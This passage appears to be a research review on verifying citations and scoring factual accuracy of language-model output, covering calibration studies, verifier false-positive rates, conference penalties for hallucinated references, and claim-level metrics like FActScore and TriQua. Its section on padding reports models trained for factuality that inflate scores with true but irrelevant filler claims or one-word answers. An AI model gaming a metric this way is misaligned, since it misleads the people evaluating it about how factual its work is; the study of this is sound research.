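Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to estimate a person's age at death to within one year, for instance, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. They were also overconfident in the set most like reference checking, where they judged answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them deliberately false.

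Models differ greatly in the quality of the probabilities they state. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that asked for an exact word from a well-known book, a task somewhat like recalling a page number. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, did worst, at 0.367.

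These studies evaluate whole answers. Abbasli and colleagues instead split each answer into atomic claims of at most 15 words and scored each claim separately. The score could use the model's confidence in the claim, the share of repeated answers that contained it, or a mixture of both. For GPT-4o on trivia questions, this improved calibration, reducing ECE from 0.090 to 0.006, but the best mixture gave no weight to the model's confidence. The scores also became worse at separating right from wrong, with AUROC falling from 0.765 to 0.623, and the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.208.

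On questions built around common misconceptions, the same method had an ECE of 0.412 for GPT-4o. The model assigned high confidence to false claims, so the method gave them high scores. Invented references could cause the same failure if a model assigns them as much confidence as real ones.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.235 on scientific claims. Combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning reduced this to 0.129, which is still a large error for a score meant to be read as a probability.

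A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on the confidence measure. A verifier should therefore not ask a chatbot to rate a reference in the conversation where the chatbot wrote it. Pasting the reference into a new conversation as the user's text should reduce the bias.

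### Treating a model's verdict as evidence

A verifier can use a language model without trusting its stated confidence by asking only for a yes or no, measuring how often its answers are wrong, and treating each answer as one more piece of imperfect evidence. *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025) proposes this for national statistical offices. A conventional record-linkage program first scores every pair of records, an open-source language model then judges only the most uncertain pairs, and Bayes' rule combines the two results. In the paper's experiments, this significantly reduced the work left for human reviewers.

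To derive the update, let s be the chance that the model says "yes" to a matching pair, and f the chance that it says "yes" to a non-matching one. The match probability P from the first step gives odds of P ÷ (1 − P). Then:

- after a "yes", new odds = old odds × s ÷ f
- after a "no", new odds = old odds × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

These are the formulas for a field that agrees or disagrees, with s as its m-probability and f as its u-probability, so the verdict is another field. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, a "yes" adds 3.17 to the total weight and a "no" subtracts 3.17.

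Reference A's lowest score with agreement levels is 0.41, where every wrong candidate resembled the reference. A "yes" would raise this to 0.86 and a "no" would lower it to 0.07. If a person reviews everything between 0.1 and 0.9, Reference A would still need review after a "yes" but not after a "no".

The update assumes that the two sources make independent errors, which is doubtful because the language model reads the same title and authors that produced the first score. An invented reference that resembles a real paper may mislead both sources. Suppose the model wrongly says "yes" to 60% of such references instead of 10%. A "yes" then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and A's match probability should rise to 0.51, not 0.86. The remedy is to measure s and f on the uncertain pairs the model will judge, since error rates from easy pairs would make its verdicts look too reliable.

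A test set with equal numbers of matches and non-matches is good for measuring s and f, because each concerns only one kind of pair. But it can't show how much reviewing the model would save on a real reference list, which has a different mix of matches and non-matches and a different share of pairs that start out uncertain.

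## Thresholds, false accusations and human review

Even with a calibrated probability, an editor has to decide how likely fabrication must be before accusing an author. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let P be the probability that a reference is fabricated. Let c_FP be the cost of accusing someone whose reference is real, and c_FN the cost of letting a fabricated reference through. Accusing the author has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of P × c_FN. Accusing is therefore cheaper when

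P × c_FN > (1 − P) × c_FP

which rearranges to

P > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95.

A 0.95 probability of fabrication, or odds of about 20 to 1, is hard to reach when few references are fabricated. If 2% are fabricated, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the evidence has to multiply them by about 980. The flag in the earlier example multiplied them by 18. Even a verifier that caught every fabricated reference would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for its flag alone to justify an accusation.

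P also differs from one minus the match probability, because a reference with no match may describe a real work that the database lacks. Suppose a verifier gives a 96% probability that no record matches a reference. If 29% of unmatched references are fabricated, as in the earlier example of database gaps, P is 0.96 × 0.29, or about 0.28.

An editor can also ask a person to check the reference. Suppose a check costs r and always gives the right answer. Checking is cheaper than doing nothing when P × c_FN > r, and cheaper than accusing when (1 − P) × c_FP > r. The review band is therefore

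r ÷ c_FN < P < 1 − r ÷ c_FP

If a miss has a loss of 1, a false accusation 20 and a human check 0.1, a person should check any item for which an accusation has a probability between 0.1 and 0.995 of being correct. The option to check raises the threshold for an automatic accusation from 0.95 to 0.995. Fellegi and Sunter's rule also leaves a middle band to a person, but it sets the limits by tolerated error rates instead of losses.

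When authors check their own manuscripts, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, but a miss could get the paper rejected. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold for checking a reference is 1 ÷ 51, or just under 2%. With a base rate of 2%, an author without a verifier should check every reference. A verifier helps mainly by identifying references the author can skip, since the probability for an unflagged one in the earlier example was only 0.2%.

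### The penalties now in force

False accusations have become more costly because several venues now punish authors for a single fabricated reference.

The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. According to its retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026), a program extracted the references and checked them against databases and the web. The program had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged, for example, real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them again. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, turning it down without a normal decision based on reviews, but authors could appeal.

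ICLR (2025) also warned that very poor reviews with hallucinated references violate its code of ethics, and that the reviewers responsible could have their own submissions desk-rejected.

ACL, a language-processing conference, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. An automated system flagged references in the final versions, and senior committee members confirmed that the cited works did not exist. ACL considers citing nonexistent work an ethics violation, whether a person or a language model wrote the reference. The programme chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. The rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

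For EMNLP 2026, another language-processing conference, GPTZero announced that its detector would check every reference in every submission and that senior committee members would verify the ones it flagged. The conference could desk-reject a paper with any unverifiable reference and bar its authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

The preprint server arXiv bans authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output (X thread quoted in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced this in the thread and not on a formal arXiv page. 404 Media reports that Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and comments the model left in the text. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv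 looks for such papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can also submit complaints.

Most of these rules do not clearly separate corrupted references from fabricated ones:

| Venue | Penalty | Grounds | Separates corrupted from fabricated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Desk rejection, with appeal | Non-existent documents or "egregiously incorrect" details | No |
| ACL 2026 | Desk rejection, even after acceptance | Non-existent literature | In principle, but without a definition |
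| EMNLP 2026 | Possible desk rejection and loss of the right to submit | Any unverifiable reference | No |
| arXiv | One-year ban, then only peer-reviewed papers | Clear evidence of unchecked model output | Not explicitly |

ICLR's wording would probably cover Reference B, because its authors are invented, but not Reference A. ACL's wording might cover B, depending on whether B counts as a reference to Self-Refine. EMNLP's "unverifiable" could include a correct reference to a work that no database lists.

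arXiv's rule depends on whether the authors checked the output, which is a different question from whether the work exists. Dietterich lists "incorrect references" among the errors that authors are responsible for, but gives "hallucinated references" as evidence for a ban. Tay takes the main target to be references to non-existent works, and doesn't count a slightly wrong year. But a real title with a dozen invented co-authors could be better evidence of carelessness with a language model than a non-existent paper copied from Google Scholar.

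The machine-learning conference ICML has the clearest rule. Kim and colleagues report that its 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with even a roughly similar title. The instructions exclude a swapped author list, a few missing authors, and a real but incorrect venue. Neither A nor B would count as hallucinated, since both titles are close to the real one.

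If one flagged reference is enough to punish a whole paper, the risk of a false accusation grows with the number of references. Shmatko and Esau measured a false positive rate of 0.5% for GPTZero's detector. If mistakes are independent, a paper with 50 real references has a 22% chance of at least one false flag. Among 19,525 such papers, about 4,300 would be wrongly suspected without human review. At a false positive rate of 5%, each paper's chance of a false flag would be 92%.

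### How often verifiers flag real references

HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, is the most detailed test of these mistakes. It contains 2,526 BibTeX references. Of these, 1,036 are valid, and most of those come from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the others by altering real references. They also included references generated by language models, examples written by hand and 108 hallucinated references from real incidents.

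The benchmark has 14 types of error, which fall into three groups by how hard they are for a person to verify:

- **Easy:** a DOI that doesn't resolve, a non-existent venue, placeholder authors, or a year in the future.
- **Medium:** real authors with an invented title, a real paper with the wrong venue or another paper's authors, a preprint cited as a conference paper, a real DOI with invented details, a mixture of several papers, or an author list with the middle names missing.
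- **Hard:** a title that is wrong by a word or two, a realistic but wholly invented paper, or a preprint with the wrong venue and year.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 independent verifiers on 1,119 of the references. One only looked up DOIs, and the other 12 were language models working without search. The table shows six of them, with the precision each would have if 2% of references were hallucinated.

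| Verifier | Detection rate | False positive rate | Expected calibration error | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 0.082 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.297 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.052 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.041 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.190 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.316 | 2.6% |

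False positive rates ranged from 0.043 for the DOI lookup to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision:

precision = (0.476 × 0.02) ÷ (0.476 × 0.02 + 0.050 × 0.98) = 0.163

About five in six of its flags would be false. The DOI lookup has a lower false positive rate but worse precision, because it catches so few hallucinated references. Precision depends on the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Newer models will have different rates, but the calculation is the same.

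Kim and colleagues estimate that a conference with 10,000 submissions has about half a million references. If 2% are hallucinated, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly flag 4,760 of them, miss 5,240 and wrongly flag 24,500 real references. If each flag took five minutes to check, reviewers would need over 2,400 hours.

Under the costs given earlier, a person should check a reference if its probability of being fabricated is above 0.1. Only flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models bring the probability to this level. After a flag from GPT-5.1, the probability is 0.04, which is too low to justify a check unless checks cost less or misses cost more.

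The verifier with the best precision has one of the worst calibration errors, so its confidence can't be used as P. Even the well-calibrated Claude models need a correction, because 54% of the references in the benchmark were hallucinated. If a verifier assigns a 90% probability that a reference is hallucinated, and this is accurate on the benchmark, the probability is only about 13% where 2% of references are hallucinated.

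### Why more searching can mean more false flags

In this test, searching databases often didn't help language models recognise real papers. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database lookups for each reference, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 12.7% without tools to 43.1% when it could use the researchers' own checking program.

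Kim and colleagues attribute this to models flagging a reference as soon as one database has no record of it. To test this, they took search results from Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and applied three rules to the same results:

| Flag the reference if | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half the databases confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
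| All three databases lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title reduces false flags by a factor of 15. However, this rule misses most hallucinated references, since many of them have the title of a real paper. A verifier therefore has to compare the other fields as well.

False positive rates also change with conditions a conference may not control. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate rose to 75.9% because the model often flagged papers it didn't recognise. Claude Opus 4.7's rate hardly changed. On a sample of 150 references, shorter instructions reduced GPT-5.1's rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. Between May and September 2026, Opus's rate on the main test rose from 7.2% to 15.4% with the same instructions and settings, apparently because the service behind the model's name had changed. A conference should therefore measure its verifier's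 false positive rate on its own submissions shortly before using the verifier.

### Checking in two stages

Kim and colleagues got much better results by using a language model only for difficult references. Their rule-based program, bibtex-updater, first searches several databases and chooses the closest record, weighting title similarity at 70% and author similarity at 30%. It then compares the record's fields with those in the reference and labels the reference verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only uncertain references go to a language model, which can make up to five lookups.

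The program decided 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached a verdict on 153 and left 84 unresolved. If the unresolved references count as flagged, the two stages together caught 99.0% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. If 2% of references were hallucinated, the precision would be 35%, about twice that of the best independent verifier.

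These results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's tests partly mirror the tool's checks. They therefore treat the results as an upper bound and leave the tool out of their ranking. On a second set of 831 references, the tool's false positive rate was 5.8%, which would give a precision of 26%. On biomedical references, the rate was 18.9%, which would give a precision of about 10%.

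The choice of valid references also favours programs that search databases. Kim and colleagues kept a valid reference only if at least two databases contained its title. A real reference list includes theses, workshop papers and reports that no database holds, and these are the works most likely to cause a false accusation.

### A different definition, a different winner

Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types cover references to real papers with wrong details: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as published, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. They make up 139 of the 519 hallucinated references in the second set. A copy editor would want a verifier to flag all of these, but a programme chair looking for invented papers would not.

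Kim and colleagues scored 20 systems in three ways. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both false accusations and missed errors and is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for random guessing.

| Treatment of real papers with wrong details | Two-stage system | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count flags as false accusations | 0.668 | 0.688 |

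The two-stage system ranks first under the first two treatments, but bibtex-updater ranks first under the third because it flags 59.7% of the real papers with wrong details, while the two-stage system flags 99.3%. Between the first treatment and the third, 16 of the 20 systems change rank.

A conference that bought the verifier with the best published score could therefore falsely accuse more authors of making up references than one that bought a lower-ranked verifier. Reporting each field's result separately would avoid this.

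### From 17.0% to 0.14%

An audit can also overstate fabrication because of mistakes in its program. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. A reader's question prompted a re-audit of the same papers. The re-audit, published in November 2026, found 13 fabricated references, or 0.14% of those it could check.

The first version read the references from PDFs and labelled many DOIs as hallucinated because extraction had damaged them. It also recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

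İlter traced all 939 citations that the first version had labeled phantoms and found that none was fabricated. The new program automatically verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files and were probably fragments of tables and captions. The first version had also missed all 13 fabricated references, nine of them because they were in papers it couldn't read.

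### What the middle band contains

The new program still couldn't classify 326 references with confidence. It found only a partial match for 277, no match for 37, and an identifier that led to a different work for 12. İlter then judged them all by hand:

| Verdict | References |
|---|---|
| Real, as cited or under a later title | 189 |
| Blog posts, reports, theses and similar sources | 79 |
| Real but missing from the databases | 19 |
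| Real but damaged during extraction | 18 |
| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real with an altered title or author name | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Eight of the 13 fabricated references were partial matches, and References A and B would probably be too. B's title has a similarity of 0.83, below the cut-off of 0.85. A's title scores 0.89, but İlter also required each long word in the title to have a close counterpart in the record, and "Improvement" has none. The partial matches therefore include both honest mistakes and the fabrications that are hardest to detect.

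A second automatic check did little to isolate the chimeric references. It looked for references with a title similar to a real paper's but different authors. Of the 67 references it found, only two were chimeric, out of nine in the whole collection. Of the other seven, five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real paper, and two passed as title variants by the same authors.

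A reviewer who read only the 49 references with no match or a mismatched identifier would find five fabrications, about one in ten. Finding the other eight would mean reading 277 partial matches, about 35 for each fabrication. If missing a fabrication counts ten times as much as checking a reference, as assumed earlier, the reviewer should read the 49 but not the 277, and would miss eight of the 13 fabrications. Reading the partial matches is worthwhile only if a miss counts at least 35 times as much as a check.

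A better score for the partial matches could reduce this work by putting the most suspicious first. Match weights might help because they combine the title, authors, year and venue, but nobody has tested them on these references. Eleven of the 13 known fabrications were in two papers, where about 2% of references were fabricated, compared with about 0.02% in the other 48. After confirming one fabricated reference, a reviewer should therefore read the rest of that paper's list more carefully.

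Asking several language models to vote is a poor substitute for human review. Kim and colleagues had three models judge 80 hallucinated references from real incidents and 52 real papers that an earlier version of HALLMARK had wrongly labelled hallucinated. The majority vote was correct for 97.5% of the hallucinated references but only 32.7% of the real papers. Because the models tended to make the same mistake, their agreement was weak evidence against an author.

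The re-audit may also have missed some fabrications. Its first pass accepted references by title or identifier without comparing authors, so a real title with an invented author list, a common kind of hallucination, would have counted as verified. İlter also judged 280 of the 326 uncertain references from the record already found and general knowledge, without searching for each one.

### Estimating a rate without judging any reference

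*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates only an overall rate of fabrication. It covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

The audit searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 4.9% had no match. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, and a second search used corrected titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar removed more.

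The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose. The estimate is the size of this rise.

For example, suppose 0.8% of references went unmatched before language models and 1.2% do now. Among 100,000 new references, 1,200 would be unmatched, and about 800 of these would be expected even without language models. This gives an estimate of 400 hallucinated references, but the calculation doesn't show which ones they are. Each of the 1,200 has a one in three chance of being hallucinated, which is high enough to justify a check but far too low to justify an accusation.

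The researchers used the same reasoning to study who cites hallucinated works, using each unmatched reference's date to estimate the probability that it was hallucinated rather than classifying it as real or fake. On arXiv, authors who cited hallucinated works had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, so penalties are likely to fall most heavily on inexperienced researchers.

By August 2025, the estimated share of hallucinated references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If these trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 would be 146,932 hallucinated references. The method assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their earlier level. If authors began citing more sources that databases don't cover, the estimate would count some real works as hallucinated. It also leaves out references with real titles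 and invented authors, because the audit checks only titles.

Ordinary screening and peer review catch few of these references. By the audit's estimate, 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

### Precision at realistic base rates

An audit of a whole literature can provide the base rate needed to interpret a flag, though it can't prove that any one author is at fault. The next table shows the share of flags that would be correct at four base rates, given HALLMARK's detection and false positive rates.

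| Source of the references | Base rate | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| İlter's 50 surveys | 0.14% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |
| Kim and colleagues' assumption | 2% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| References that models wrote for Topaz and colleagues | 55.4% | 72% | 92% | 97% |

The figures are approximate because HALLMARK also counts some real papers with wrong details as hallucinated. Still, the 2% rate that Kim and colleagues assume is close to the rate on SSRN and about five times the rate on arXiv. At arXiv's rate, even the two-stage system would raise about ten false alarms for every fabricated reference it caught.

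When the base rate of fabricated references is close to zero, every reference a verifier flags can be real, as happened in a small test by Tay. Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve real papers before citing them, and ran them through a verifier. The verifier matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with problems such as a missing DOI, a title from an earlier version, or a dropped word that turned "Cite Unseen" into "Unseen".

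## How claim-level fact-checking metrics treat partly correct claims

Factual statements, like references, can be partly correct. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1992 in California" is right except for the year, which was 1993. A statement like this has no ready-made fields, so most checkers first split a text into atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each. They judge each claim separately and then combine the results. A text can therefore be partly correct, but each claim either passes or fails.

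### Split, search, judge and count

The usual procedure has four steps. A language model splits the text into claims, a search finds evidence for each claim, a language model judges whether the evidence supports it, and a formula combines the verdicts.

This became the standard approach after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to check biographies. They score each response by its factual precision:

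precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is the average precision of its responses, meaning the share of claims in each that a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, backs. It leaves out prompts the model declined to answer. When people checked biographies written by three systems of the time, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, although their verdicts on individual claims were less reliable.

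Precision favours short answers, because a model that states one safe fact scores 100%. SAFE, a metric from 2024 that searches the web instead of Wikipedia, adds a measure of how much the response covers. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give its formulas. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the number that counts as a complete answer, then:

recall up to K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

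F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1@K is 0 if the response has no supported claims. With K set to 20, a response whose only claim is supported has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, so its F1@K is about 0.10.

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text, including opinions and examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state. It also gives the model the neighbouring sentences so that the model can replace a pronoun with a name. In a comparison across eight kinds of text, annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

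VeriScore's claims are longer than atomic ones because they keep any details of time and place needed to identify the event. VeriScore would treat the sentence about NVIDIA as a single claim, and it counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. The sentence would therefore get no credit because the year is wrong.

Later metrics have mostly kept this procedure. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore by using a small model trained to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). VeriScore is also still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

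### The argument for atomic claims

Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Some earlier researchers labeled such sentences "partial support", but Min and colleagues object that the label's definition may be subjective, so annotators often disagree. Others counted a sentence as supported only if all of it was, which gives a mostly accurate text a score of zero, the same as a mostly false one.

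Atomic claims should avoid both problems. The argument goes as follows:

1. We can split a text into claims so small that a source either supports each one or doesn't.
2. Together, the claims say exactly what the text said.
3. Every claim is equally important.
4. So the share of supported claims measures how correct the text is, and no claim needs the label "partly supported".

Min and colleagues state the first and third premises as assumptions and leave the second implicit. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because they thought their assumptions held reasonably well there. The score in the conclusion is field accuracy applied to claims instead of fields, so it has the same problem of deciding how finely to divide what is being scored.

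### Small claims can still be nearly right

The first premise fails for some ordinary claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. One was that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but the date on Wikipedia is November 2020. Another was that a baseball player was the league's "Pitcher of the Year", when he had been its "Pitcher of the Week".

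Splitting a text into claims shows how many of them are wrong, but not how wrong each one is. If a date has the right month but the wrong year, we could split it further and give credit for the month. But a claim that wrongly names a player "Pitcher of the Year" has no smaller true-or-false part that captures how close it came. A claim-level metric gives it the same zero as a claim that the player won a Nobel Prize.

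"Unsupported" also covers claims that may be true. In seven of the 30 cases, the problem was usually that Wikipedia didn't mention something it would be expected to mention. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with web search results and got the following verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 176 |
| Contradicted | 9 |
| Inconclusive | 135 |

Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues combined contradicted claims with claims that nobody could settle from the search results, and labeled both "unsupported". About 94% of the unsupported claims were of the second kind. Grouping them with contradicted claims is the same mistake as treating a reference as fabricated because a database has no record of it.

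A probability for each claim would keep some of this information. FactReasoner, the assessor that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use, calculates one from a network of claims and retrieved passages. Each claim starts at 0.5, and passages that support or contradict it move the probability up or down. But the program labels every claim above 0.5 as true before it calculates precision. Three claims with a probability of 0.6 each therefore give a precision of 100%, although on average only 1.8 of them would be true if the probabilities are calibrated. Averaging the probabilities would give 60%.

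### How splitting changes the score

The same sentence can get very different scores depending on how a program divides it:

| Claims extracted from the NVIDIA sentence | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Huang founded NVIDIA; it was founded in 1992; it was founded in California | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The same three claims, plus "NVIDIA is a company" | 3 of 4 | 75% |

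Song and colleagues found that SAFE produced claims of the kind shown in the last row. From one passage about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, it extracted "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two overlapping claims about how good a museum it is. Such overlaps let one piece of information count several times.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that FActScore is sensitive to how the text is split into claims, and warns that a method that gives a higher score may not split the text better. The splits also vary between runs of the same method. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

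Replacing the models inside a metric can change its scores a lot without changing how it ranks systems. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with two open models, one to split the text into claims and one to judge them. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, and Alpaca 65B's from 55.6% to 37.1%. Yet the ten models tested stayed in the same order, and the correlation with the original scores was above 0.99. A FActScore is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of a text is true.

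### Claims that lose their context

The second premise fails when a claim means something different on its own. The simplest case is an unresolved pronoun. FActScore extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography, and a checker that sees only this sentence can't tell whose credits to look up.

Losing the source of a statement is more serious. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Facebook post says a set of photographs shows the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's method split this into two claims that put less emphasis on the post. The post may well say this even if the photographs show something else, so a checker could mark a true report of a false statement as false.

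Some claims can't be split without losing their point. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. We can confirm that Johnson was impeached and that some people hold this view, but neither fact shows that his impeachment led to that view.

Leaving claims unsplit also has risks. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks AI-written research reports, states that its checker sometimes fails to verify a minor claim inside a longer sentence. In one of *CREDENCE*'s scientific examples, the system reached the right verdict only after isolating the decisive part of the claim, the direction of an effect on nerve cells.

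### Padding with true but trivial claims

The third premise, that every claim has equal weight, makes these metrics easy to game. Suppose a biography makes 28 claims, of which 12 are supported, and K is 20. Its precision is 0.43, its recall is 0.60 and its F1@K is 0.50. If the model adds eight true but irrelevant claims, 20 of the 36 claims are supported. Recall rises to 1 and F1@K to 0.71, although all 16 unsupported claims remain.

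Amatya and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained a small Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality and scored its responses with VeriScore. They call a claim "filler" if the evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. For each version of the model that wrote at length, 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies contained filler. One of the training methods rewarded supported claims, and the reward rose with the amount of filler.

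Removing irrelevant claims reduced precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions. These drops are upper limits because the relevance filter also removed relevant claims. Among claims whose relevance two annotators agreed on, 99% of those the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

A model can also score well by saying very little if the metric uses precision alone. One training method taught the model to answer in about one word. This version had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response and its recall was 1.9%.

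### Weighting claims and restoring their context

*Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses the problem of equal weight by counting important facts more when it measures recall. It compiles a list of facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how well the response covers the important ones. Padding a response with facts that aren't on the list doesn't raise its recall. But someone still has to decide how important each fact is, which brings back some of the judgment that atomic claims were supposed to remove.

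*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that weighting claims is not enough, because a flat list of true and false claims can't represent how facts are ordered or grouped. If a response describes five events accurately but in the wrong order, every claim on the list may still pass.

Rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own helps with lost context but can introduce errors. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) found that VeriScore produced the most self-contained claims of three systems but sometimes added information that wasn't in the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding any claim that the original text doesn't support, which would catch such additions. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests an alternative to rewriting, in which the checker judges each atomic claim a second time with the full original claim as context.

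TriQua is the closest of these metrics to field-by-field scoring. It represents a claim as a core statement with optional qualifiers, such as a time or place, and keeps the statement and its qualifiers together when it searches for evidence. The verifier then marks which parts are wrong, and the score is the share of distinct parts that are supported. In the NVIDIA sentence, the core statement and the place are right but the year is wrong, so TriQua gives it 2 of 3, while VeriScore would give it 0.

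Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored for FActScore. With five language models as judges, TriQua's average error was 4% to 10% smaller than VeriScore's. Scoring the parts of each claim separately also made its average error 11% to 18% smaller than that of a version that gave no credit to a claim with any wrong part.

This is good evidence that partial credit brings TriQua closer to human scores. But the human scores were shares of atomic claims, so the test favours metrics that count small pieces and can't show that small pieces are the right thing to count.

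TriQua's parts also have equal weight. If the verifier marked only the name as wrong, "Marie Curie founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" would also score 2 of 3. Most readers would consider this a much worse error than a founding date that is off by a year.

Short claims may be better left unsplit. Liu and colleagues also tested the systems on claims paired with the relevant evidence, where the task was to decide whether the evidence supported the whole claim. Giving the judge the unsplit claim worked best, with an F1 of 86.2% for one model and 87.6% for another. TriQua reached 85.9% and 83.5%, and VeriScore 83.6% and 82.5%.

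A likely reason is that small mistakes add up. If a claim counts as supported only when all its parts are, wrongly rejecting one part means rejecting the whole claim. Suppose a true claim has five parts and the judge accepts each one 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the judge accepts the whole claim about 77% of the time.

### How far to trust current scores

The choice of evidence can affect a score more than the text does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the training methods changed. *MedScore* (2025) also found that the verification method greatly changed the scores of medical answers.

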